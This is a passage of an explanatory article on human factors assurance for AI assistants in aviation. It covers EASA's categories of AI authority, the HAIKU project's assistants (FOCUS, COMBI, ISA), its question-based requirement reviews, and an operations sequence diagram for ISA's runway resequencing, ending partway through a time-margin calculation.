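# Human factors assurance for AI in aviation: design requirements, task blueprints and resilience analysis before certification

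## What human factors assurance is and why AI assistants need it

Human factors is the study of what people at work can notice, remember, decide and do with the equipment, procedures and colleagues around them. In human factors assurance, specialists apply this study to gather evidence, before a new cockpit display or control-tower tool enters service, that pilots or controllers can work with it safely and effectively, both on ordinary days and when something has failed. Certification is a separate step, in which a regulator formally finds that a design meets the applicable safety rules. The regulator weighs evidence about human performance among other things.

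European aviation already has procedures for this work. The certification standard CS 25.1302 sets human factors requirements for cockpit controls and displays. Air traffic control has no equivalent Europe-wide rule, but designers can use the Human Performance Assessment Process of SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, to build an argued case for their design. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, traces such procedures to decades of incident reports, research and operational experience, and doubts that experience can accumulate fast enough to keep up with AI. Guidance lagged behind technology when airlines replaced dials with the computer screens of the "glass cockpit". A spate of automation-related accidents followed, and Charles Billings's principles of human-centred automation, which aviation has largely kept to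 since, came only afterwards, in the 1990s.

### What changes when the tool is an AI system

An intelligent assistant is an AI system that advises a pilot or controller, or acts alongside them, during operations. Ordinary automation does what its programmers specified, and a software analyst can in principle explain every output. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, and theoretical training cannot teach a pilot to follow the calculation behind a particular piece of advice. Designers therefore have to add operational explainability, which means giving reasons in the terms pilots or controllers use at work. Kirwan argues that crews will reject the assistant's advice if they never come to trust it.

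The assistant also changes the pilot's job. Pilots currently train to take over when automation fails, which requires them to know what it was doing. This is harder to keep track of when the pilot and the assistant share tasks and perhaps pass them back and forth.

Kaliardos, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, has argued that AI in aviation is essentially more automation, which would mean that existing methods can cope with it. Kirwan partly agrees, but thinks the argument fails once an AI system begins to take initiative and negotiate with its users. He adds that opacity causes trouble well before that point, because even a system that only gives advice can surprise or confuse the person receiving it. For now, opacity matters more, since he says no AI-based system in civil aviation yet negotiates with front-line staff or starts tasks on its own initiative.

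In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover when it fails.

### Six categories of AI, and the line between 2A and 2B

What the assurance has to cover depends largely on how much an assistant is allowed to do by itself. EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) sorts AI systems into three levels, each divided in two. The sorting is based on authority, which EASA uses to mean the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

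| Category | What the AI system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers, organises or analyses information, including predictions | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports a choice between courses of action, such as a suggested radio frequency that the user accepts or amends | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction, such as configuring an aircraft for its approach | Full |
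| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions in relative independence, as a "virtual co-pilot" might | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person steps in upon an alert, as when one operator supervises a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

Category 1A corresponds to the machine-learning support that aviation already uses. At the far end, in 3B, nobody can intervene.

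For assistants, the most important boundary within Level 2 is between cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, follows a division of tasks that the designers set in advance, and reports what it has decided or done. The user can cross-check every decision and stop every action. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a common goal, maintain a shared representation of the situation and can divide the tasks differently as events unfold, so communication between them becomes essential. (EASA uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but acknowledges that an AI system has a representation of the situation and no awareness of it.) In EASA's example of collaboration during a descent, the AI system manages the speed using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude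 and trim and does not touch the throttle.

EASA uses two terms to distinguish the categories precisely. The *allocation scheme* is the full range of tasks that either party could receive, and it stays fixed in both 2A and 2B. The *allocation pattern* is the set of tasks the system holds at a given moment, which is predefined in 2A but can change in real time in 2B. A team examining a 2A system can therefore write down beforehand who does what at each step, while a team examining a 2B system has to consider every division of work that might arise and the transitions between them.

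A system's category stays the same throughout a flight. It is based on the most the system can do, and EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. The scheme is still growing. EASA's 2026 conference paper shows a Level 0 below the others, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August extends the guidance to Level 3.

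### Why the work starts before the design is settled

Suppose a new tool puts its warnings in a corner of the screen where controllers seldom look. If a specialist notices this while the screen is still a mock-up, the designer moves the warnings. If nobody notices until the software is finished and the consoles are installed, managers will tell controllers to look in the corner more often. Kirwan argues that when human factors work comes late, training is the only significant thing left to change, and that training people to operate a poorly designed system is a poor strategy. His logic is hard to fault, but he offers it as a principle of human-centred design, without measurements of how much an early start saves.

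Engineers describe how far a design has come by its technology readiness level, or TRL, on a scale that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in operation). NASA devised the scale, and aviation uses it in both Europe and North America. Different human questions come up along the way:

- At TRL 1 and 2, designers explore the concept. They decide who will be in charge when the AI is operating, whether one person or a team will use it, and whether people will interact with it by keyboard, touchscreen, speech or gesture.
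- At TRL 3 and 4, the first prototypes appear, and users can walk through scenarios with them.
- At TRL 5 and 6, the team refines the prototype until operational staff can test a full demonstration in a realistic simulator. Risk studies look at the errors that occurred there and at others that could occur in service.
- From TRL 7 to 9, the organisation prepares for deployment, with training, staffing, ethics and acceptance by the workforce among its concerns.

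Kirwan considers readiness levels 3 to 6 critical because that is when designers decide how person and machine will interact. Starting earlier leaves more room for change but gives the specialists less to examine, and at low readiness levels a project may have to mark whole areas of the review "to be decided". Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, report that their analyses work best when licensed staff have a simulation or mock-up to try, though the design need not be mature. At roughly levels 3 to 6, a simulation or mock-up exists and the designers can still change it.

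### HAIKU and its assistants

The process comes from HAIKU, a research project that the European Union funded from 2022 to 2025. CORDIS's *AI Digital Assistants for aviation safety*, the EU's public entry for the project, lists two interdependent kinds of planned output: prototype assistants for pilots, controllers and other aviation users, and new methods for designing and assuring them. The project also aimed to define what "explainable" should mean in each application, on the assumption that a pilot in an emergency and a controller in a tower may need different kinds of explanation. HAIKU had six use cases, including a chatbot for airport passengers and an AI manager for drone traffic. In three of the six, a person and an AI system work together on a live operational task.

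FOCUS, the Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations, helps a pilot flying alone through the impaired thinking that can follow a shock such as a lightning strike and last about twenty seconds. It detects the shock from the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then uses eye tracking to check whether the pilot is looking where the emergency procedure requires, and highlights the right instrument if not. This help continues until the pilot feels in control and cancels it.

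When a two-pilot crew can reach neither their destination nor their planned alternate, COMBI finds up to three suitable airports in less than a minute, a task that would take the crew alone 12 to 15 minutes. The crew then choose an airport and can query COMBI's reasoning. Kirwan places COMBI at 2A/2B because of this exchange, but it looks closer to 1B in EASA's table because the crew make the choice and carry it out.

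The third assistant, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is the worked example in the 2024 paper. Skyway, a Spanish provider of air traffic services, is developing the prototype for the control tower of a single-runway airport. Arrivals and departures must take turns on the runway, and the controller manages the order. A neural network computes the best sequence, and ISA shows it as a number on each aircraft's electronic strip, a small panel on the controller's screen.

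Kirwan and colleagues' example of ISA depends on the positions and speeds of aircraft, updated in real time, though they do not list all of its inputs. A Ryanair flight is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second and a British Airways flight to land third. The British Airways aircraft then approaches faster than expected, leaving too little time for KLM to depart before it lands. ISA therefore moves British Airways to position 2, ahead of the KLM departure, and an arrow on the strip marks the move. The controller can call up a one-line explanation, in this case that the take-off window has become too short. The developers expect ISA to look further ahead than a controller can at present, and so to reduce go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and circles back.

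In the later account, Kirwan reports that ISA puts its suggested change into effect after "a certain short period of time" if the controller does nothing. The 2024 paper describes the sequence updating in real time but does not mention this delay. ISA belongs in category 2A because it can act without the controller's answer; an assistant that proposed a sequence and waited for an answer would belong in 1B. ISA's rule also matches the sixth step on the ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, where the human has a limited time to veto the computer before it acts.

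The rule treats the controller's silence as agreement. The change goes through whether the controller has read the new sequence and agrees with it or is busy on the radio and has not seen it. No test of the neural network's accuracy would reveal this problem, because the suggestion itself may be good. To find it, somebody has to examine what the controller is doing before the time runs out.

### The stages of the process and the people who carry them out

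Kirwan and colleagues chose to adapt a good set of existing methods for HAIKU because, they reason, advanced forms of human-AI teaming may one day require new techniques, but nobody yet knows what those will be. They chose HURID (Human Risk-Informed Design), a toolkit from SAFEMODE, an earlier EU project on air and sea transport. According to SAFEMODE's *Approach & methodology*, the project planned to collect reports of incidents and normal operations, select and customise established human factors methods, and test the result on case studies. It acknowledged that records contain few extreme events and no future ones, and planned to fill this gap with simulator sessions and invented scenarios. The gap is severe for HAIKU because its cockpit and tower assistants are prototypes, with no accident record to learn from.

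The adapted process has six stages:

1. The team compares the planned system with a list of human factors requirements, which had grown to 165 by 2025.
2. It draws a task blueprint, or operations sequence diagram, showing in time order what the person and the AI each perceive, work out and do.
3. It carries out a resilience analysis, checking whether person and AI together could withstand known kinds of failure in people, hardware, procedures or surroundings. The candidate methods are SHELL, HAZOP and STPA.
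4. Licensed pilots or controllers use the system in simulations.
5. The organisation trains its staff and tests whether it is ready to operate the system.
6. Once the system is in service, the organisation monitors it and adapts.

The published accounts differ on which stage comes first. The abstract of the 2024 paper *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* puts task analysis first, requirements second and a "Human HAZOP" third, but the paper itself starts with requirements. The order matters little because the stages iterate. Kirwan and colleagues draw the process as a single pass but say it has feedback loops wherever the design needs them. For instance, the blueprint gives context for judging the requirements, so a team that began with the requirements has good reason to revisit them once it has drawn the blueprint. Earlier stages also inform later ones.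 After going through the requirements, the FOCUS designers had a plan for a HAZOP and new questions for their second round of simulations.

For the last stage, Kirwan argues that the first six to twelve months of operation are critical because most AI systems keep learning. However, EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that their developers have frozen by the time of approval. With a frozen model, monitoring would have to look for other kinds of drift, such as changes in the traffic or in how controllers use the tool.

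A review team led by a human factors specialist carries out the first three stages. The team also includes the design owner, who is the client, one or more of the AI developers, and one or more operational users, meaning pilots or controllers who have already tried the concept in a simulation or mock-up. Each member has knowledge that the others lack. With ISA, for example, the developer can explain what makes the network recalculate, while the controller knows what else is happening in the tower at that moment. Because they work together, the team can often agree a design change on the spot. Kirwan and colleagues estimate that each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus preparation, which is light by the standards of safety work.

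The people who own and build the system help decide whether it satisfies the requirements, even though they have an interest in the outcome. This does little harm when the aim is to improve a prototype, because the owner benefits from hearing about faults early. A regulator who wanted independent proof of safety would have to look for it elsewhere.

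## Checking the design against human factors requirements

The review team treats the requirements as a list of questions and works through them together, usually in about a day. For each question the members look at the concept of operations, which describes who does what with the planned system and under which conditions, and agree on an answer. Kirwan and colleagues allow four outcomes:

- *Yes*: the design satisfies the requirement.
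- *Not applicable*: the requirement has no bearing on this system.
- *To be decided*: nobody can judge yet, so the team returns to the question when the design is more mature or when the next simulation can test it.
- *No*: the designers have to change something.

The team writes a short justification beside each answer. With ISA, for example, the team had to judge whether the new display was placed where it would help controllers without hindering critical work. They answered yes, because ISA appears on the screen that controllers already use, and added that the panels with explanations must not block the controllers' view. The note is more useful than the "yes" because it gives the designer something to check.

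Kirwan and colleagues think the design changes justify the exercise. Teams do not always keep to the four answers. The ISA team wrote "Y/N" where it had settled only part of a question, and other teams combined "yes" or "no" with "to be decided".

### From SESAR's claims to HAIKU's questions

HAIKU's specialists built on existing methods. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, launched a method called the Human Factors Case in 2004, and SESAR's partners drew on it to develop their Human Performance Assessment Process between 2010 and 2014. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011), the main difference from earlier methods was that a project had to make arguments about human performance and support them with evidence.

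*Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR* (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017) uses "argument" to mean a claim that a project has to prove. The claims fall into four areas: human roles, the human and the system, teams and communication, and the transition into operation, which includes training, staffing and general acceptance. Each broad claim is divided into narrower ones. For instance, to prove that the human role suits human capabilities and limitations, a project has to show that roles and responsibilities are clear and exhaustive, which in turn requires showing that the role descriptions cover every task a human operator will perform. For each claim, the assessment process defines the evidence needed and suggests ways to obtain it, such as a task analysis, a workshop or a real-time simulation.

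Kirwan and colleagues adopted SESAR's requirements and added questions about trust, explainability and AI failure, bringing the set to 160 questions in nine areas by 2024. A year later, in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan presented 165 questions in eight areas but did not explain the regrouping. He wrote the original set before EASA published its latest guidance and later aligned the two, so they now share 51 questions. HAIKU's set is much larger because it also covers topics outside EASA's current focus, such as staffing and pay.

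To find the new questions, Kirwan reviewed seventy years of human factors research and considered how each major idea would apply to an AI assistant. He admits that the choice of ideas is somewhat subjective. One comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including stepping in when the automation fails. Kirwan drew on this and related work to ask whether a person would have enough information to take over safely if the AI gave up control unexpectedly. The set also keeps conventional requirements, such as avoiding display clutter, because an AI assistant with a cluttered display would still be hard to use.

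| Area | Questions | An example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do pilots or controllers take part in hazard studies? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the human reject a task that the AI assigns? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the user see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover the situation if the AI fails? |
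| Errors and failure management | 13 | Has the user seen examples of wrong AI advice in simulator training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Has the organisation dealt with the risk that staff lose skills? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Will new or existing staff earn lower wages? |

The counts in the table come from Kirwan's breakdown of the requirements into 17 categories and subcategories. They add up to 167, but he gives the total as 165, and the January 2025 preprint has the same discrepancy. The discrepancy makes no practical difference to a review team, but anyone reporting what share of the requirements a design meets would first have to establish how many there are.

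Sense-making, the largest area, concerns whether the user understands what is happening, what will happen next and why the AI recommends what it does. Together with roles and responsibilities, it accounts for 74 of the 167 listed questions, or 44 per cent. This fits the argument that opacity and shared control distinguish an assistant from ordinary automation. Errors and failures have 13 questions, which looks few for a safety-critical system, although seven more under sense-making concern abnormal events and emergencies, and the team searches for failures separately in the resilience analysis.

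The 43 questions in the last two areas tend to go unanswered until about readiness level 7, because an early prototype has no training course to examine and no workforce to consult. But Kirwan advises teams to consider staffing early, because a dispute over jobs can end a project.

### What the ISA team answered

Kirwan and colleagues published ten of the ISA team's answers, all of them about the controller's display. The team had already held a first round of simulations with controllers. It answered "yes" to six questions, "Y/N" to three and "not applicable" to the question about fatigue from working with the AI for long periods.

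One question with a mixed answer was whether the displays and controls comply with detailed human factors guidance, for example on colour coding and brightness. ISA's developers had kept the colours of the airport's existing workstation and chosen magenta for everything that comes from ISA, so that controllers could tell its suggestions from the rest of the screen. But a distinctive colour can still be hard to read, and nobody had yet tested the magenta for contrast and luminance. The team answered "Y/N" and recorded the test as work to do. The method worked well here because the answer separated the decision to use magenta from the assumption that it would be readable, so the developers knew what to measure.

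The team considered whether the display makes it clear to the controller when the situation behind an alert has been resolved, or when the actions taken are not resolving it. They answered "yes" because the sequence changes and arrows on the electronic strips mark the change. But they added in the same justification that the arrows may need to be more apparent, because some participants had missed them in the first simulations.

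It is difficult to see why the arrows did not get a "Y/N" like the magenta, since the evidence against them was stronger. The team had not tested the magenta at all, but it had watched people fail to notice the arrows. Missing an arrow could also matter a good deal in operation, because under ISA's rule the controller's silence counts as agreement. The published answer does not give the number of participants who missed the arrows, how often they did so, or whether they learned of the change in some other way, perhaps from the new number on the strip.

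The answers about alerts have a similar weakness. The team wrote that the alert was "pretty clear" when asked whether ISA's alerts attract and direct the controller's attention without startling. It also accepted that blinking conveys urgency. But it answered "Y/N" on whether the alerts follow human factors guidance and principles, and left the matter to the next round of simulations. The team gave the first two answers, which may well be right, before running the test that would support them.

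By 2025 the team had also answered questions about ISA's reasoning. ISA estimates landing times and the distances between aircraft for Alicante airport, using a database of tens of thousands of landings. The controller cannot adjust the parameters behind the sequence, and the team recorded this as a "no" without planning to change it. The controller has only a short time to accept or reject a suggestion, and the reasons for each suggestion are simple. A crew using COMBI, who may not know the airports they are choosing among, can change its priorities. A "no" therefore does not always call for a redesign, although the original four outcomes suggest that it does. The team has to judge what the user could do with the feature in the time available.

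### The FOCUS review

The most detailed account of a review concerns FOCUS, the assistant for a startled pilot flying alone. According to the preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the session took one day in December 2023, shortly after the first simulator trials with pilots. It was held at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, where the design team works. In an eight-hour day, a team answering about 165 questions has just under three minutes for each. That is enough time to notice a problem but not to investigate it, although some questions take only seconds because they do not apply.

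The session produced 27 issues for the designers to consider, either as possible changes or as things to test in the second round of simulations. Among the matters that came out of it were:

- how the display shows whether the AI support is on or off;
- spoken guidance, to back up the highlighting of instruments;
- measures of the pilot's workload;
- how the pilot can keep a strategic overview while FOCUS directs attention to one instrument after another;
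- whether FOCUS might interfere with other alerts during an emergency;
- whether to adapt the support to individual pilots.

The spoken guidance shows how an issue led to a design change. Pilots in the first trials liked the colour-coded support but found the red too strong, and someone suggested adding a voice. The designers then added callouts such as "vertical speed", in the standard phraseology pilots already use, and tested them in the second round. Several of the other items are only topics for consideration, and Kirwan does not list all 27 or report how many led to a change.

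He credits the review with the spoken guidance, although the justification for the answer suggests that the idea came up in the simulator trials. Both could be true, since a pilot's remark can easily get lost among the results of a trial, and a question about whether the interaction suits the task gives the team an occasion to act on it. But this means nobody can tell from the published account how many of the 27 issues the designers would have found from the trials alone.

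The number 27 also doesn't show whether the review was thorough. In SESAR, Biede and Pelchen-Medwed counted the issues and benefits that specialists had recorded in 11 projects and found an average of 62 per project, ranging from 4 to 278. They attribute the differences partly to the nature and maturity of the concepts and partly to the specialists, some of whom analysed the concepts in depth while others stayed at a general level. They also question whether more issues mean a better assessment.

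Among the other teams, COMBI's developers concentrated on roles and sense-making, and ISA's on the details of interaction and on errors and failures. The safety intelligence system that HAIKU was developing at London Luton Airport was close to deployment, so the team there could discuss who would be assigned to work with the AI and what new skills they would need. Kirwan reports that the teams found the questions useful and "even provocative". This is encouraging, though the teams were part of the same project as the person who wrote the questions.

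### How much a "yes" is worth

Some of the trouble comes from the wording of one question, which combines whether the user trusts the AI without over-trusting it with whether anyone teaches the user to recognise malfunction or bad judgement. The answer for FOCUS, COMBI and ISA was a single "yes". In the justification, Kirwan explains that pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants because they knew these were prototypes, but adds that nobody had taught them to recognise aberrant behaviour. The answer to the second half should therefore have been "no", and the answer to the first half may change once pilots use the assistant as an approved product. Over-reliance is a serious enough risk to need its own question.

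A "yes" can also record a change rather than a pass. The FOCUS team answered "yes" when asked whether the concept creates or removes any roles, because a single-pilot operation removes the second pilot, a drastic change in the cockpit. Kirwan's preprint sums up the FOCUS review in a chart that colours "yes" answers green and treats them as compliance. Because the review includes questions like this one, the proportion of green is not a reliable measure of compliance.

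An answer can also be true and still leave the requirement's purpose unmet. The FOCUS team answered "yes" when asked whether the system offers at least some operational explainability, because a summary of the AI's assessment appears on the electronic flight bag, a device beside the pilot that normally holds flight documents. In the simulated emergency, the pilots had too little time to use those displays, so the explanation did not help anyone during the event for which the designers built FOCUS. Kirwan suggests that the pilot might have time for it in a less clear-cut failure, such as an electronics failure. This is plausible, but testing it would need a different trial.

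Many questions, such as whether information reaches the user in a "timely fashion" or whether the display is "uncluttered", have no pass mark, so two teams looking at the same screen can give opposite answers in good faith. SESAR's process reduces this problem by specifying what evidence would satisfy each claim. HAIKU's published questions have no such specification, so the team chooses its evidence when it writes the justification. Sometimes the evidence is a simulation with licensed pilots. At other times it is the opinion of the people present, as with ISA's single line of explanation, which the justification describes as "deemed sufficient" without identifying who made the judgement.

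Having an operational user and a human factors specialist on the team provides some protection, because either can contradict the designer. Experience in SESAR suggests that this may not be enough. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed warned that projects might apply the process merely to show conformance, and they found no system for reviewing the content of assessments against common criteria.

They also found that projects often leave human performance issues unresolved. They expected projects to have closed most of these issues by the end of the stage that SESAR calls V3, just before industrial development. The nine projects with usable data had closed 30 per cent on average, and the best had closed 64 per cent. They thought this might be partly because some concepts were less mature than the projects declared. The figures matter for HAIKU's "to be decided" answers because the method depends on a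 team coming back to them, perhaps years later and with different members. The team will only do so if somebody has the job of keeping the list.

Kirwan gives three reasons in the preprint for phrasing the requirements as questions. He meant them to support designers and product teams, not to serve as a regulator's certification tool. He also argues that nobody yet knows the best solution to many problems in human-AI teaming, so it is better to raise the issue and let the designers solve it. Finally, he expects questions to engage people more than statements do.

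*Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) gives the second reason some outside support. It reports on a workshop where designers of digital assistants for aviation were still debating how to instil trust in such a system, and even whether they needed human-AI teaming or could use AI simply as a tool. A fixed numerical standard for trust would be premature while practitioners disagree about these issues, and of little use to a project at readiness level 1 or 2, which has nothing to measure. Designers can use a question throughout development, first to prompt discussion, later as the basis for a test and perhaps finally as a formal requirement.

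This is a good defence of the questions, but a weaker one of the answers. In a design discussion, a mistaken "no" wastes some time and "to be decided" keeps the question open, but a mistaken "yes" ends the discussion. If the main purpose is to help designers find problems, the team should demand the strongest evidence before writing "yes", which is where the published examples are weakest. It would help considerably if the team withheld a "yes" whenever the justification contained a "though" or a "but".

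### Turning a question into a requirement that a design can fail

ISA's team was asked whether alerts gain and direct the user's attention without startling, and replied that the alert was pretty clear. A design could hardly fail this question as it stands, because the question does not specify how soon or how often the user must notice the alert, or how busy the user is at the time. It also covers both attention and startle, which can conflict, since a louder or brighter alert is easier to notice and more likely to startle.

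For ISA, a measurable version of the first half might read as follows:

> During simulated peak traffic with normal radio work, the controller can state the new runway sequence unprompted within the first half of the period for objecting, in at least 95 per cent of sequence changes.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own, but the requirement now specifies the person, the conditions, the response, the time limit and the success rate. It also concerns what the controller knows rather than whether they saw a particular arrow. A controller who misses the arrow but reads the new number on the strip passes, and the designers can still replace the arrow with something better. The part about startle would become a separate requirement, for example that no alert causes a controller to break off an instruction mid-sentence.

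To test the requirement, an experimenter could pause the simulation at the halfway point, blank the screen and ask the controller to recall the current order. Researchers already use such pauses to measure situation awareness. Some pauses should come when ISA has changed nothing, because controllers who learn that a pause always follows a change will start looking for changes.

The required success rate determines how much testing the team needs. If controllers notice only 95 per cent of changes, the probability that they notice *n* in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 59. A team that observes 59 changes with no misses can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. With one miss, it needs 93 changes for the same claim. To claim a rate of at least 99 per cent, it needs 299 changes with no misses. This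 calculation applies only if the observations are independent. Several changes seen by the same controller are not independent, so the team should spread the observations over as many controllers as it can recruit.

A prototype team with a handful of volunteers may not be able to do this for every question, and a pass mark would make little sense for some, such as whether staff think the AI is a good idea. The team could reserve the effort for cases where a wrong "yes" would be dangerous, and ISA's sequence changes are an obvious candidate. To choose a sensible time limit for these changes, the team has to look beyond the wording and find out when the period for objecting begins, how long it lasts and what else the controller is doing during those seconds.

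## Drawing the task blueprint: who does what, and when

Under ISA's rule, a controller has a limited time to object to a new runway order. To judge whether that time is long enough, the review team has to see ISA's steps and the controller's steps on the same timeline. Kirwan and colleagues show both in an operations sequence diagram, or task blueprint.

Human factors engineers were using such diagrams by about 1960 to divide tasks between people and machines, set the order of operations and judge the layout of equipment. The US defence handbook *MIL-HDBK-46855 Revision A* (1999) contains a sample diagram, a key to the symbols and a spatial version. The diagrams worked better in some fields than in others, and in the 1990s practitioners redesigned the format so that engineers and operational experts could read it more easily. They also tied it more closely to the information a person needs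 at each point, which is where an AI assistant is most likely to cause problems.

### Lanes, steps and the time axis

Each party to the task has its own lane. For ISA, the diagram needs at least four: the AI system, the controller's display, the controller, and other people such as pilots and colleagues in the tower. The AI system and its display need separate lanes because ISA can calculate a new order before the display shows it, and the controller can only respond to what is on the screen.

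Each step in a lane has a type. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) organises human behaviour by the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American military strategist John Boyd devised to describe combat. A sequence diagram can divide steps in much the same way. The controller observes that a number has changed, orients by working out what this means for the waiting aircraft, decides whether the new order will work and acts by accepting or rejecting it. ISA's lane has corresponding steps for receiving data, calculating an order and sending it to the display. In the traditional notation, each type of step has its own symbol.

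Arrows between the lanes show information passing from one party to another, and much of the analysis is following them. If a step in the controller's lane needs information that no arrow carries, the design has a gap. An arrow that reaches the controller's lane shows only that the information is available, so the team also has to ask what the controller would be looking at or listening to when it arrives.

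Time runs along the other axis, and Kirwan and colleagues normally lay out the whole diagram on a single timeline. If the axis shows only the order of steps, the team can see which steps depend on others. Adding a scale in seconds also lets them check whether the steps fit into the time available.

### Building the diagram from a scenario

The team begins with a scenario that has a definite start and end. "An aircraft speeds up" is too vague for ISA, because the controller's task depends on where the other aircraft are. If the KLM flight is waiting beside the runway, the controller can leave it there. If it has already lined up for take-off, the controller has to get it airborne quickly, move it off the runway, or send the arriving aircraft around. These two situations need separate diagrams.

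The next job is to list what the controller has to do. The usual method is hierarchical task analysis, which British psychologists developed in the 1960s because time-and-motion studies coped poorly with complex work that does not repeat itself. The analyst starts from a goal and divides it into smaller goals until the remaining steps are simple enough to examine. A "plan" at each level specifies when to carry out the steps and in what order. For ISA, part of the analysis might look like this:

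- **0.** Keep the runway order safe and efficient
  - **1.** Follow the traffic
  - **2.** Deal with a change of order
    - **2.1** Notice the change
    - **2.2** Read the new order and the reason
    - **2.3** Check it against the traffic
    - **2.4** Reject it if it will not work
  - **3.** Give instructions to the crews

*Plan for 2:* when ISA proposes a change, do 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 in turn. If the new order will not work, do 2.4. Otherwise return to 1.

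The breakdown shows that a controller's silence can mean different things. A controller who agrees with the change stops after step 2.3, while one who never noticed it has not completed step 2.1, but ISA receives the same input from both.

The analyst has to decide how finely to divide the steps. A common rule is to stop when a failure at that level would be too unlikely or too harmless to justify more detail. Moving a cursor to a button probably needs no further division, but noticing the change does, because it depends on where the controller is looking, how visible the arrow is and what else is going on.

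Analysts use procedures, the interface, interviews and observation of people at work. They assign each step to a lane, place the steps in time and draw the arrows. The task analysis covers the controller's goals, but the AI developer has to supply the information for ISA's lane, including when the network recalculates and how long the result takes to reach the screen.

It also helps to draw the task as controllers do it today, because comparing it with the future task shows which steps the assistant removes and which it adds. With ISA, for example, controllers have to find the reason for the order afterwards, a step they don't need when they work out the order themselves. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a task analysis of both current and future roles among HAIKU's planned outputs.

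Finally, the team walks through the diagram with people who do the job. A controller describes what they would look at and do at each point, while the others look for steps that are missing or in the wrong place. If simulator recordings exist, the team can compare the diagram with what several controllers did. This is a better check because experienced people often don't mention things they do without thinking.

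### One resequencing, step by step

The table sets out HAIKU's British Airways example in four lanes, with time running down the page. The British Airways flight was due to land after the KLM flight took off, but it is now approaching too fast for that. The sequence of events comes from the published descriptions of ISA. The times are invented and are counted from when the change appears on the screen.

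| Time | Crews | ISA | Display | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | British Airways approaches too fast | Calculates that KLM's take-off window is too short and moves British Airways to second place | Shows KLM second, British Airways third | Talks to another aircraft while planning for the old order |
| 0 s | British Airways keeps closing | Starts the period for objecting | Shows British Airways second, with an arrow | Is still on the radio |
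| 0–6 s | KLM waits beside the runway | Waits for an answer | Keeps showing the change | Notices the change |
| 6–10 s | | | Gives a one-line reason on request | Reads the new order and the reason |
| 10–15 s | | | | Checks the positions of the aircraft and whether KLM is ready |
| 15–18 s | | Receives any answer | Shows the result | Accepts or rejects the change |
| 30 s | | Puts the change into effect if no answer has come | Shows the order in force | Needs to know which order applies |
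| Afterwards | Follow the controller's instructions | Continues to recalculate | Updates the strips | Holds KLM or clears it for take-off |

Kirwan and colleagues write that the diagram can show where the system needs to signal something to the user, or where the human and the AI may be "out of synch". The table includes several examples.

ISA has the new order before the controller does, so the controller is working from the old one until they have noticed the change and read it. The team cannot remove this delay, but it can measure it and ask what the controller might do in the meantime. The worst case would be clearing KLM for take-off on the old order.

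The published descriptions don't make clear whether the "2" on the British Airways strip is a proposal until the period for objecting ends, or already the planned order. A controller who mistakes a proposal for a settled order may think there is nothing left to decide. A colleague who takes over or glances at the screen during those seconds may be unable to tell which it is. The display could avoid this by showing proposed and agreed orders differently, for example with an outlined number that becomes solid once the order is agreed.

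The controller may also have information that ISA lacks. For example, the KLM crew may have just said by radio that they need another two minutes, or the controller may have told them to line up. Unless somebody enters this into the system, ISA will calculate without it, and its suggestion may look wrong to the controller for reasons that the one-line explanation cannot cover.

If the controller rejects the change and the aircraft keep moving as before, ISA's inputs have hardly altered, so the network may well produce the same order again. The developers have to decide whether a rejection blocks that suggestion, and for how long. Repeating it every few seconds would be a nuisance, but blocking it permanently could leave the controller without useful advice when the situation gets worse.

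The British Airways flight could also slow down again before the controller has answered. If ISA then proposes another order, the team needs to know whether the clock restarts and which proposal the "reject" button applies to. The team also needs to know what happens when controllers switch ISA off, which *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says they can do whenever they choose to work without it. Once ISA is off, the strips should not keep showing its last order as if it were current.

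These points arise even when every component works and the controller is attentive, so the team can find them by drawing normal operation carefully before adding any failures to the diagram.

### Calculating the time margin

Once the steps have durations, the team can calculate the margin, which is the time available minus the sum of the step times. The figures here are invented. Suppose that ISA gives the controller 30 seconds, and that the controller takes on average 6 seconds to notice the change, 4 to read it, 5 to check it and 3 to act:

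> margin = 30 − (6 + 4 + 5 + 3) = 12 seconds

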